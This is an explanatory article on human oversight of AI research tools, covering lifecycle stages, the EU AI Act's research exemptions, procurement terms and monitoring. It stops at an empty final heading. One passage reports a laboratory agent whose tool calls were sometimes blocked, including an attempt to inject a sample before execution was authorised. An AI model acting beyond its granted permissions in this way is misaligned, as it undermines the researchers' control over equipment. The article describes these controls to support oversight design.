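# Human oversight of AI research tools from design to withdrawal

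## AI research tools and the stages of their oversight

An AI research tool is an AI model, service or agent that people use to carry out or support scientific research. Researchers use such tools to search literature, sort papers, analyse data, write code and, in some laboratories, run instruments. Human oversight of a tool means that people have the ability and the duty to understand, check, override and stop it. Oversight starts before anyone uses the tool and continues until its removal, because a tool that passed its tests at launch can later change, break or disappear, often because of a decision by a company unaware of the studies that depend on it.

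Many studies do depend on such companies. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) audited 74,029 papers on natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle human language. Of the papers published since 2023, nearly half used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, meaning one whose provider does not release its weights (the learned numbers inside it). By June 2026, a third of all the closed-model papers relied on at least one model that its provider had already shut down. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact snapshot, meaning one fixed, dated version, even though researchers in this field study language models. If a provider admitted to a fault in one snapshot, readers of most of these papers could not tell whether the fault affected the results.

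Suppose a university team chooses, tests and launches an AI research tool, then moves on to its next project. The provider later changes the model, but nobody repeats the tests, and a doctoral student who notices odd results has nobody to tell. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in its definition of human oversight as a "deliberate" activity, which an organisation has to assign to particular people, who need training and a place in its structure. The paper also warns of an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. An organisation therefore also has to give the people it names that power, which is probably harder than naming them.

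### An invented example: screening abstracts

A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, and reviewers usually begin by screening thousands of abstracts to exclude the irrelevant ones. In a hypothetical example, a university service makes this first pass with a hosted language model, which runs on the provider's computers. A review team submits 12,000 abstracts, of which 600 are relevant. The service excludes about 11,000 and passes the rest to the reviewers. Its recall, the share of relevant abstracts that it finds, is normally 95%, so it finds 570 and misses 30. Then the provider changes the model without announcing it. Recall falls to 88%, so the service now finds 528 and misses 72.

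The 42 extra losses are hard for reviewers to notice. The service still excludes about 11,000 abstracts, and the share it excludes wrongly has risen from roughly one in 370 to one in 150. Among the papers that reach the reviewers, the share that is relevant has fallen from 57% to 53%. The review's conclusion may not change if the lost papers are small studies that agree with the rest, but it could change if one of them is a large trial.

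These rates are realistic. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, three language models screened titles and abstracts for five reviews with recall between about 77% and 100%. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* reports an average recall of 83.6%, plus or minus 17 points, over 12,360 runs with different prompts, models and reviews. A drop of seven points is small beside that spread. A person screening alone also has an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study, a figure cited in *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025), which was written for Cochrane and three other organisations that publish or support such reviews. In the example, that rate would mean losing 78 papers, so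 the degraded service is about as good as one unaided person. But the team accepted a loss of 30, planned its other checks around that number, and will publish a recall figure that is no longer true.

### Who can inspect, change and stop a tool

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, uses the term "AI actors" for everyone with an active role in a system's lifecycle, including those who deploy or operate it. For research tools, the main actors are the provider, which develops a model or system and offers it under its own name; the deployer, usually a university, institute or funder, which uses the system under its own authority; and the researchers who work with the output. Their legal duties are separate from their practical ability to act, which depends mostly on where the tool runs.

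| Kind of tool | Who can inspect it | Who can change it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted commercial model | The provider; users see only what goes in and what comes out | The provider; users control their prompts, settings and choice among the versions on offer | The provider, for everyone; the deployer, for its own users |
| Specialised research service built on a hosted model | The service company sees its own software, but not the inside of another company's model | The service company and the model's provider, independently | Either company; the deployer can end its own use |
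| Model that the institution runs itself | The institution, down to the weights | The institution | The institution |
| Agent acting on computers or laboratory equipment | Whoever holds the logs of its actions; access to the model depends on where it runs | Whoever maintains the model, the surrounding software or the agent's permissions | The laboratory, if it controls the path from agent to equipment |

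Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* that researchers often have limited control over a hosted model's updates, changes in behaviour and withdrawal. A deployer can reduce the uncertainty by requesting a snapshot, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", instead of an alias, such as "GPT-4o", which the provider can point to a different snapshot over time. The provider still decides how long the snapshot stays available. A university can stop using a hosted model in minutes, but it cannot keep the model running once the provider withdraws it.

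A specialised service adds a second company whose decisions matter. Wolfrath and colleagues counted 8,931 mentions of widely used models and products in biomedical abstracts. About 10% of these mentions referred to products with no published release or retirement schedule for individual versions, such as OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service. A researcher using such a product can record little more than its name and the date, and may still not know which model produced the answer.

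Institutions that run a model themselves usually start from open weights, which anyone can download and keep. Nobody outside the institution can then alter or withdraw its copy. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) advise research organisations to use tools they govern themselves "whenever possible and necessary", mainly to protect data. A locally run model can still perform poorly. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* reports that two Llama models, run locally to screen abstracts, achieved recall of 67.5% and 80% on a hand-labelled sample, which it judges too low to let either model exclude papers on its own. Dong and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models often keep the training data and code hidden. An institution can therefore freeze such a model and test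 it repeatedly without learning why it fails on a certain kind of abstract.

Agents are different because their errors can be actions. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) connected an agent built on Claude Opus 5, a hosted model, to an instrument that separates chemical mixtures and identifies the molecules in them. The agent's task was to find the best oxidant for making an organic dye. A researcher approved the limits of the campaign once (the objective, the method, the samples allowed and the number of injections) and turned on execution with a separate switch. The agent could not reach the instrument directly. Software checked every request and refused or deferred 12 of the 465 tool calls, including an attempt to inject a sample before the researcher had turned on execution.

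This design is attractive because it gave the laboratory a way to limit and stop an agent whose underlying model it did not control. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, however, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface offered no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was written directly into the campaign record, bypassing the approval step. The software checks worked in real operation, but no one used the emergency stop during the campaign, so the evidence for it is still only its design. The stop is designed to block further submissions until a person releases it, while runs already in progress stay under the laboratory's own controls.

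Authority over the equipment can also vary by account. On the laboratory platform in *La Agente Óptima* (2026), an agent's key lets it start and stop campaigns, but only an operator's key can place the whole platform under maintenance. The platform runs simulations by default and uses real devices only after an explicit configuration change.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Three terms describe how closely people take part in a system's work. The European Commission's guidelines, in their third version of May 2026, summarise them from the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI:

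- **Human-in-the-loop** means that a person intervenes in every decision cycle of the system. The guidelines add that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable.
- **Human-on-the-loop** means that people intervene while designing the system and then monitor how it operates.
- **Human-in-command** means that people oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, societal, legal and ethical effects, and can decide when and how to use it in any particular situation.

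A single tool can combine these three forms of oversight. In the screening example, a reviewer reads each of the roughly 1,000 abstracts that the service passes on, so there is a human in the loop for those. There is at most a human on the loop for the 11,000 exclusions, which include all 72 missing papers. If a university tells its review teams that "a human checks the results", that is true only of the abstracts passed on. Being in command is a separate power, which lets somebody at the university decide that the service is fine for a quick survey of a field but unsuitable for a review that will guide treatment.

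In the dye campaign, the agent worked for up to 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher. During that longest stretch, it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. The researcher had delegated those choices in advance and could revoke execution at any time, but that power is useful only while someone is paying attention.

Gaube and colleagues classify oversight by what people monitor. Real-time oversight covers single outputs, as when a reviewer corrects one wrong decision. Systemic oversight covers performance over many cases and leads to redesign or retraining, and compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. A fall in recall from 95% to 88% is nearly impossible to notice in real time because each wrong exclusion looks like an ordinary one, so someone has to check the aggregate results.

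### From design to retirement

The OECD describes a lifecycle that runs from planning and design through data collection, model building, testing, deployment, and operation and monitoring to retirement. The Australian government's technical standard, in *AI system lifecycle*, groups similar phases under three headings: discover, operate and retire. Both treat the order as loose. A problem found in operation can send people back to the design, and the OECD adds that the decision to retire a system may come at any point during operation. For an institution that mostly uses other people's models, it makes sense to count change and suspension separately from ordinary operation, giving six stages in all, because an outside decision or a suspected fault calls for somebody with authority.

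**Design.** Someone must be able to decide whether to use an AI tool for the task, which kind to use, and how much error the research can tolerate. Flemyng and colleagues advise review authors to settle this while writing the protocol, by asking who will use the review, what risk of error is acceptable, and what could reduce that risk. In the screening example, a person decides at this stage whether to accept losing 30 of 600 papers. This is also the easiest time to name whoever will be responsible in two years.

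**Testing.** A person must be able to refuse to launch the tool. Published evaluations help to the extent that their subject matter resembles the task. Where review authors remain unsure, Flemyng and colleagues suggest piloting the tool within the review. A pilot takes time and skill, so the review authors have to judge whether the tool will save enough to justify it.

**Use.** Researchers must be able to reject a tool's output, so they need enough knowledge of the subject to recognise a bad output and enough time to check. The European Commission holds researchers ultimately responsible for their scientific output, whatever tool they used, and suggests that references to a tool include its name, version and date. If a fault is found later, these details help identify which results came from the affected version.

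**Change.** When a tool differs from the one that people tested, someone must decide whether the approval still holds. Biranchi Poudyal argues in Internet Policy Review's *University AI updates need renewed academic approval* that a university that has approved an AI system must question its legitimacy again when an update changes how students are assessed. Poudyal writes about marking, but the same reasoning applies to screening, because the university approved a service with 95% recall and not one with 88%. It can accept the new version after a fresh test, return to an older snapshot if the provider still offers one, or stop using the service. Each option depends on somebody noticing the change, which is difficult when the provider makes a silent (undisclosed) update. This stage also covers changes by the deployer's own staff, as with the injection limit in the dye campaign.

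**Suspension.** Someone must be able to halt the tool, or one of its functions, on suspicion, before anyone has proved a fault. The EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to safely halt the systems it classes as high-risk. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), however, the Act leaves open who may order the halt, on what evidence and with what expertise, and what follows if the halt comes too late or was wrong. An institution has to answer those questions itself. A review team can stop sending abstracts to the screening service, but if it cannot suspend the service for other teams, the service will keep excluding abstracts from their reviews while the first team investigates. Whoever orders the suspension needs to decide how the work continues in the meantime and who may switch the service back on.

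**Retirement.** Who can decide to retire a tool depends heavily on the kind of tool. A provider may announce that it will shut down a hosted model, which is called deprecation, and the deployer can then choose when to stop using it only up to the shutdown date. A model on the university's own servers has no such date, so it can keep running long after the last person who understood it has left, unless someone is responsible for ending it. In both cases a person has to decide what to keep and direct the decommissioning, which means safely removing the tool along with its data, access rights and dependent systems. For the screening service, the records to keep would include the list of 11,000 exclusions and the model version behind each one, because the published review will still rely on those exclusions.

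## Legal and professional duties of providers, institutions and researchers

Someone must be able to reject, halt or retire an AI research tool, but no general law requires every institution to appoint that person. In the European Union, whether an institution must do so depends on the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which has applied in stages since February 2025. The Act imposes its heaviest duties for uses that can threaten people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A screening service that starts to miss more relevant papers may spoil a systematic review, but the Act does not mainly address that kind of harm.

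Four questions are usually enough to determine which duties apply under the Act. The first is whether the exemption for scientific research covers the tool. The second, if it does not, is whether the work is still at a stage before release. The third is whether the tool is "high-risk" as the Act defines it, and the fourth is whether it is built on a general-purpose model, whose provider has its own duties.

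### The exemption for research tools

Article 2(6) exempts an AI system or model, and its output, from the Act if it was both developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Legally, putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, either to a deployer or for the developer's own use, so a laboratory that builds a tool and starts using it has put it into service without selling anything.

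The exemption applies only to systems that are both developed and used solely for research. A chatbot that a company developed for the general public is not exempt, even if every user at an institute is a chemist. A diagnostic model that a research group developed for a study is also not exempt if a hospital then uses it on ordinary patients.

Recital 25 confirms this reading. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, which guide its interpretation but create no duties. This one restates the exemption and specifies that any other AI system remains subject to the Act when people use it for research. The exemption therefore depends on the tool and its purpose, and does not extend to other software that a researcher finds useful. *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026), a post by the European trustworthy AI research project THEMIS 5.0, also warns other projects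 that taking part in publicly funded research does not automatically exempt a system.

### Work before release

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on an AI system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service, even if the purpose is entirely commercial. A company developing a literature tool for sale can rely on this exclusion until it releases the tool, which must then comply with whichever parts of the Act apply to it.

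The Act's exclusion for research and development before market release does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The European Commission omits this exception from its one-sentence summary, which places research, development and prototyping before market release outside the Act. A research team relying on the summary could wrongly conclude that a trial on patients or pupils is exempt because the product is not yet on sale.

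### High-risk tools, and the many that are not

Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product before sale. Annex I lists the relevant product laws, including those on medical devices. Under Article 6(2), a system is also high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives scoring exams and sorting CVs as examples. A provider can argue that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people.

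Scientific research is not one of the high-risk areas listed in Annex III, so a tool is not high-risk merely because it falls outside the research exemption. The Act covers most tools for searching literature, writing code or analysing data, but its rules on human oversight, record-keeping, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents do not apply to them.

The remaining duties are light. Article 4, as amended in July 2026, requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Under Article 50's transparency rules, as CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements* explains, providers must design certain systems so that users know they are dealing with an AI, and must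 add machine-readable marks to generated content.

Neither duty would help the review team in the screening example, because the service's recall could fall even if staff were well trained and every output was correctly marked. The high-risk rules do not apply to the service, so they would not require its provider to watch for the drop or report it.

### The model underneath

Many research tools run on a general-purpose AI model, whose provider has duties even when the tool itself is low-risk. EOC's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a Cypriot repost of Commission guidance, classes a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

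The model's provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, and keep that information up to date. Providers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

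The model provider's duty to inform those who build on the model is the most useful one for research. A university that builds its own screening service on a hosted model is entitled to the model's documentation, because the university is the provider of the finished service. If a university instead buys a finished service from a specialised company, the documentation goes to the company. Even up-to-date documentation may not show that a new snapshot of the model excludes more of the relevant abstracts, since the model's provider has probably never tested it on screening abstracts.

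A university that adapts a model does not usually become a model provider itself. The Commission's guidance sets an indicative threshold of a third of the computing power used to train the original model, far more than most research groups use for fine-tuning.

The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of how the EU enforces its rules.

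### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It changed other paragraphs of Article 2 but left both research exclusions as they were.

The amending regulation dates Parliament's position to 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision to 29 June. Parliament's own record of the vote, European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), also gives 16 June. A timeline from Parliament's research service, European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 29 May as the date lawmakers adopted the amendment, which is almost certainly a mistake. The regulation carries the date 8 July 2026,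 when the two institutions signed it, and it entered into force on 27 July.

| Status of the tool or model | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt research tool | None under the Act | Not applicable |
| Covered, but not high-risk | Support for staff AI literacy; transparency, where Article 50 applies | Literacy since 2 February 2025, in a softer form since 27 July 2026; transparency since 2 August 2026, with marking by 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
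| High-risk use listed in Annex III | Risk management, human oversight, records, monitoring and incident reporting, divided between provider and deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in a product covered by Annex I | Similar duties, which the Commission may reduce where product law already gives equal protection | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose model | Documentation, information for companies building on the model, copyright policy, training summary | 2 August 2025 for new models; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

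If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, it becomes subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Providers therefore have an incentive to delay major improvements to older systems, since these would make the duties apply sooner. A public university that buys an older system needs to find out whether it counts as a public authority for this purpose.

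Despite the postponement, only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had been published by October 2026, according to Parliament's timeline. It covers quality management, and the rest were still in development. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply. With most standards missing, providers preparing for 2027 have to work out much of the detail themselves for now.

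### Four cases

Suppose a university group trains a model to predict how mutations change a protein, and uses it only to choose which experiments to run. Article 2(6) exempts the model and its predictions because the group developed it and put it into service solely for research. The model also would not count as general-purpose under the Commission's test, however much computing power its training took, because it generates protein sequences or scores, not language or images. If a hospital began using it to interpret patients' genetic tests, the exemption would not cover that use, and the hospital would have to check whether the model was now a medical device.

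An exempt model can still be badly wrong. The duty to check it comes entirely from research integrity, institutional policy and any contract or grant that applies.

A company sells a literature tool that finds and summarises papers. Its customers include universities, law firms, journalists and students, so research is not the tool's sole purpose. The tool is not high-risk, because finding papers is not a use listed in Annex III. The company has transparency duties if the tool chats with users or generates text, and a university that uses the tool has to support its staff's AI literacy. If the university wants notice of model changes, a record of versions or help with a suspected fault, it has to get them by contract.

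Annex III covers a university's use of AI to rank applicants for a degree or a research post, because the first use affects access to education and the second concerns recruitment. The university is unlikely to be exempt on the ground that the system poses "no significant risk", because ranking people by their personal characteristics is normally profiling. From 2 December 2027 the university will therefore have to assign human oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs. These duties apply even if the applicants are scientists or the computer science department wrote the software.

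The university's position is harder if its admissions office gives the job to a general chatbot. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The European Union amended this article in 2026 to specify that the original provider must supply technical documentation, information about known limits and ways the system fails, and access for testing. But the original provider has no duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A university that ignores such a term could take on a provider's legal duties without the information it needs to fulfil them.

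Researchers can still study ranking systems before release. Article 2(8) should cover tests on old applications if the results affect nobody's admission. If an admissions officer looks at the ranking before making a real decision, the work is hard to describe as a laboratory test.

A company and a teaching hospital test medical device software for finding tumours in scans. The company intends to sell the software, so research is not its sole purpose. The exemption in Article 2(8) covers development, including tests on stored scans that do not affect anyone's care. It does not cover a trial in which doctors see the software's output while treating patients, because that is testing in real-world conditions.

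If the device needs assessment by an outside body, as most diagnostic software does, the AI in it will be high-risk from 2 August 2028. Medical device law governs the trial both before and after that date. The 2026 amendment also extends the Act's scheme for real-world testing, previously limited to Annex III systems, to products such as medical devices. The scheme requires safeguards, including a testing plan and, as a rule, participants' informed consent. Other laws on such trials still apply.

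The legal duties that will apply to the device are not yet settled. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where product law already protects people well enough to limit the Act's requirements. The requirements it may limit include human oversight. A team designing a trial now would be unwise to assume either that all the Act's requirements will apply or that medical device law will replace them.

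### How narrow is the research exemption?

The Act does not define scientific research, and most of the dispute is about the word "sole". On a narrow reading, any commercial or practical purpose alongside the research ends the exemption. On a broader reading, a system can serve scientific research even when a company helps fund it and hopes to use the findings. The broader reading draws on recital 25, which begins with respect for freedom of science and refers to research and development together.

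The narrow reading fits the wording better but is hard to reconcile with how universities work. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out that publicly funded projects may have to involve industry partners because their grants oblige them to transfer knowledge. A funder could therefore require the activity that puts a project's exemption in doubt. The article adds that when non-profit groups distribute AI tools for social benefit, this might count as real-world use. It also warns that leaving real-world testing unclear could let organisations use research to avoid the rules, or lead legitimate researchers to give up on studies that the law allows.

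Commercial tools made only for scientists are another hard case. A company that sells instrument-control software exclusively to laboratories could argue that it developed the product for research and that every customer uses it for research. But Article 2(6) refers to putting a system into service and does not mention placing it on the market, and recital 25 keeps other tools used in research under the Act. The company's argument might succeed, but relying on it to sell a product would be risky.

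For most research tools, though, the answer makes little difference, because a low-risk tool that loses the exemption becomes subject only to light duties on literacy and transparency. The dispute matters most in medicine, education and employment, where losing the exemption can trigger the full high-risk rules. Researchers are also most likely to test tools on people in these fields.

The Commission knows that stakeholders want more detail on the research exemptions, particularly for pre-clinical research and the development of medical products. Interoperable Europe, its portal on digital public services, reported the request in January 2026. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces the request, which cites Articles 2(6) and 2(8). No dedicated guidance on the two exemptions appears to have been published by early December 2026. The Commission did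 publish draft guidelines on high-risk classification, which were open for consultation from 19 May to 23 June according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a note from an Irish law firm. Those guidelines concern a question that arises only once a tool is outside the exemption.

Until guidance is available, an institution that relies on the exemption would be wise to record who developed the tool, what it is for and who uses it, and to review that record when any of these changes. Taking on a new industry partner or using the tool with a real patient for the first time can change the legal position, even if the software stays the same.

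### What European research guidelines add

The Act imposes few requirements on most research tools, so much of their oversight depends on professional standards. The main European text on generative AI is the Commission's living guidelines, which it develops with countries and research organisations through the European Research Area (ERA) Forum. The current fourth edition dates from October 2026. The Commission describes the guidelines as non-binding and gives precedence to the law and to the specific rules of institutions and funders. It also says that the recommendations apply existing principles of research integrity and do not create new requirements.

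Researchers remain responsible for their output. In the third edition, the European Commission rules out AI systems as authors because authorship implies agency and responsibility. Researchers should check both the references a tool supplies and its summaries of them, since a tool can give a false summary of a real paper. They should also take into account that the same input can produce different outputs, and discuss the tool's limitations when they report their results. According to the fourth edition's introduction, researchers, other users and "the institutions with which they are affiliated" are accountable.

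Naming the institution matters because a researcher may have no way to discover the fault. A researcher who reads every summary carefully can catch an invented finding, but cannot tell from the summaries that the tool missed a paper. Holding the researcher alone responsible for the tool's recall would be close to the illusion of control that Gaube and colleagues describe.

The guidelines advise research organisations to govern their own tools where they can and to monitor how their staff use generative AI. Without monitoring, a university cannot warn the right people when a tool fails. For example, if the library learns that a screening service has degraded, it needs to know which review teams used the service and when.

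The guidelines offer much less on what should happen after a fault. Their recommendations do not appear to set out how to report an incident, who may suspend a tool or how to retire one. According to the European Commission's announcement, *ERA Living Guidelines on the responsible use of Generative AI in research* (2026), the October revision added material on agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) and more detail on peer review and the evaluation of funding proposals. The announcement mentions oversight, accountability and reliability as growing concerns with agents, but does not list procedures for incidents, suspension or retirement among the additions. An institution that adopts the guidelines as its whole AI policy would still have to write these procedures itself.

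A funder can be much stricter in its own field. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds researchers across Europe, bars its reviewers from delegating the understanding or evaluation of a proposal to AI. Under the ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), reviewers may not upload any part of a proposal to an online tool. They also may not have a model on their own computer summarise the proposal instead of reading it, because they would still be delegating their judgement even though the proposal stays confidential. They may use AI to polish their language or search for information on a topic. Annex III does not name the evaluation of research grants, so the ERC's rule clearly limits a use of AI that the Act may leave unrestricted.

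### The United States

The best-known American framework, the AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published it in January 2023 for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Unlike the ERA guidelines, it covers a system's whole life, including safe decommissioning, which makes it more useful for oversight in that respect. NIST cannot fine a university for ignoring the framework, which becomes binding only through other means, such as a contract, a grant condition or an institution's own policy.

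Federal agencies have firmer rules for their own use of AI. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, requires minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, continued monitoring and human oversight. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must stop any high-impact use that does not comply, unless they have a waiver.

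This duty to discontinue is clearer than anything in the ERA guidelines, but it barely applies to ordinary academic research. Accepting a federal grant does not make a university a federal agency, and a tool that searches papers is rarely used to make decisions about a person's rights or safety. The rule is more likely to matter where an agency itself uses AI in patient care or other safety-critical work. An American university with a faulty screening service is therefore in much the same position as a European one. It may stop using the service, and probably should, but these rules do not require it to.

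## Preparing for oversight before a tool is used

An institution can write an incident procedure after something goes wrong, but it cannot go back and measure how well a tool worked before it changed. If nobody tested the screening service while its recall was 95%, a later result of 88% does not show whether the service has got worse. The provider may no longer offer the old snapshot for comparison. Nobody can reliably recreate missing logs either, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently the next time. A university also loses most of its bargaining power over contract terms once it signs.

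The law requires few of these preparations for most research tools, but some official guidance is useful as a template. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guideline on human oversight of high-risk systems. The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* advises organisations in general to record who in the supply chain is accountable for monitoring performance, human intervention and handling faults.

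The screening service's supply chain consists of the model's provider and the university, which built the service and deploys it. AESIA expects the provider to supply the technical means of oversight, such as a way to stop the system. The deployer has to identify its requirements, test whether the system meets them and make sure it still meets them in use.

### Purpose and owner

The first thing to record is what people will use the tool for, on what material, and what they must not use it for. The university might approve the service for abstracts of drug trials but exclude interview studies, because nobody has tested it on them. The library can refer to this record when a new team asks to join. If there is no record, people can start using the service on untested subjects without breaking a rule. The Australian Government recommends reviewing each use separately, since a tool's risks can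 vary greatly between uses.

The next record names an owner and a deputy, and states what they may stop and for whom. The owner also needs the technical access to do so. A librarian who is responsible for the service but has no administrator account must first persuade somebody in IT to stop it. Having the owner switch the service off once before launch is a useful test of this access. Everyone who uses the service should know the owner's name. Someone must also be able to decide how much suspicion justifies a stop.

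### Acceptance testing on local data

An acceptance test is one the deployer runs before launch to check that a tool meets requirements set in advance. The provider's test results can help, but they rarely cover the same material as the deployer's test.

In *Right tool, right job*, Flemyng lists reasons for review authors to reject a tool without testing it, including a lack of published validation in a relevant context, performance claims that come only from the developer's own studies, and no way to monitor or audit the tool. The current advice for every tool that uses a large language model is to "proceed with mitigations", which means that review authors must either have people verify its outputs or validate the tool within their own review.

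There is no agreed standard for how well a tool must perform. CESAR, a Cochrane project that is testing AI tools on roughly 15 review updates, will drop a screening tool if its measured sensitivity (also called recall) is below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. The upper end is the highest true sensitivity reasonably compatible with the test result, so the second limit removes a tool when even an optimistic estimate is below 95%.

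This rule can miss a poor tool if the test is too small. Suppose the library tests the service on abstracts that people have already screened, of which 25 are relevant. If the service finds 22, its measured recall is 88%, but the interval extends to about 96%, so the service passes. If the test includes 200 relevant abstracts and the service finds 176, measured recall is still 88%, but the interval ends at about 92%, so the service fails. If one abstract in 20 is relevant, people have to screen about 4,000 to find 200 relevant ones. This is probably the preparation that takes the most work, unless earlier reviews can supply the abstracts. The library should keep the screened abstracts, because repeating the same test later is the simplest way to see whether the service has changed.

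AESIA also suggests testing overseers with a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether overseers notice them. The mode should run only in a test environment, since planted errors could otherwise end up in real work. In the screening example, it could show whether reviewers reject irrelevant abstracts that the service passes on, but not whether they would catch wrong exclusions, because they do not read the abstracts that the service excludes.

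### Snapshot, settings and logs

The deployer should record the exact snapshot, the prompt, the version of the surrounding software and any settings, such as the score an abstract needs to pass. Without these details, nobody can repeat the test or link its result to the version that produced it. The review's authors will also need them to fill in Cochrane's reporting template, which Flemyng reproduces. It covers the tool's name, version and date of use, and any customisation or parameters.

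AESIA recommends logging both the action the tool proposed and the action the responsible person finally took. Comparing the two shows how often reviewers overrule the tool. If they never do, they may have stopped checking. *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026), which draws on more than 1,200 sources, advises organisations to decide which events to log, what details to attach and which format to use.

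The exclusions are the most important events to log in the screening example, because no person sees them. Suppose the model changed partway through the review, and 3,000 of the 11,000 exclusions came afterwards. If the log records the time and model snapshot for each decision, the team can recheck only those 3,000, which takes 25 hours at 30 seconds each. Without the log, it has to recheck all 11,000, which takes about 92 hours. The time matters because a silent update may leave the model's name unchanged. Logs that contain confidential text need restricted access and a deletion date.

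### Alarm limits and a manual fallback

An alarm limit is a test result at which someone must act. The limit must allow for chance variation, but it also depends on how much error the research can tolerate. People should agree on it before launch, because a team with a deadline has a strong reason to decide that a poor result is acceptable. They should record the limit, who receives the alarm and what that person does first. Otherwise, each bad result is likely to start a new argument about whether it matters.

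A fallback is a way to continue the work without the tool. AESIA recommends that every system have a means of immediate deactivation, and also mentions a business continuity plan to restore the process that the system supports. For the screening service, the fallback is people reading abstracts. At 30 seconds each, 12,000 abstracts take 100 hours, so the plan needs to name the readers and budget for their time. If ten teams lose the service at once, they need 1,000 hours of reading, and somebody has to decide which reviews come first. Without a fallback, stopping the service also stops the reviews, so the owner will probably hesitate to do it.

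### Terms to agree with the supplier

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a good starting point for a contract, although they are a working document and not an official position. Under these clauses, the supplier must test the system in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks, and must keep the logs and hand them over when the contract ends. The buyer may audit the supplier once a year, or after a substantial modification. Real-time access to the logs is an optional clause that the buyer has to choose to include. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* also include a lighter version for AI that is not high-risk, and this version suits most research tools better.

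An annex to the high-risk clauses has a space for the required accuracy, which is worth filling in with a number. If a supplier has reason to think its system no longer meets the contract's requirements, it must correct the system immediately and inform the buyer. If the contract specifies 95% recall on an agreed test, a fall to 88% clearly triggers that duty, whereas if it only promises "high accuracy", the university has to argue that 88% is too low.

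In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells criticises the official commentary for giving little help with fitting the clauses into a wider contract. A university's weak bargaining power is probably a bigger obstacle. A large provider with standard terms is unlikely to rewrite them for one university. A small service company might, but if its product runs on another company's model, it can't give notice of a change to that model until it learns of the change itself.

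EU law already provides some exit terms. The EU's Data Act gives customers of most online software services a right to switch provider, with exceptions for largely custom-built services and limited trials, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Article 25 of the Act, reproduced by the data protection consultancy DATUREX, requires the contract to set a notice period of at most two months and allow at least 30 days for retrieving data. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switches the Act covers, according to Michalsons, another law firm.

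The contract must also list which data the customer can export. To protect trade secrets, a provider can withhold some data about how its service works internally, so a university should check that the list includes each decision and the model version that produced it. The provider must erase exportable data after the retrieval period unless the law requires it to keep the data, so a university that has not saved its exclusions by then could lose them. The switching right does not oblige a provider to keep a model available, so the contract needs a separate term on notice of a shutdown.

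### Approval gates

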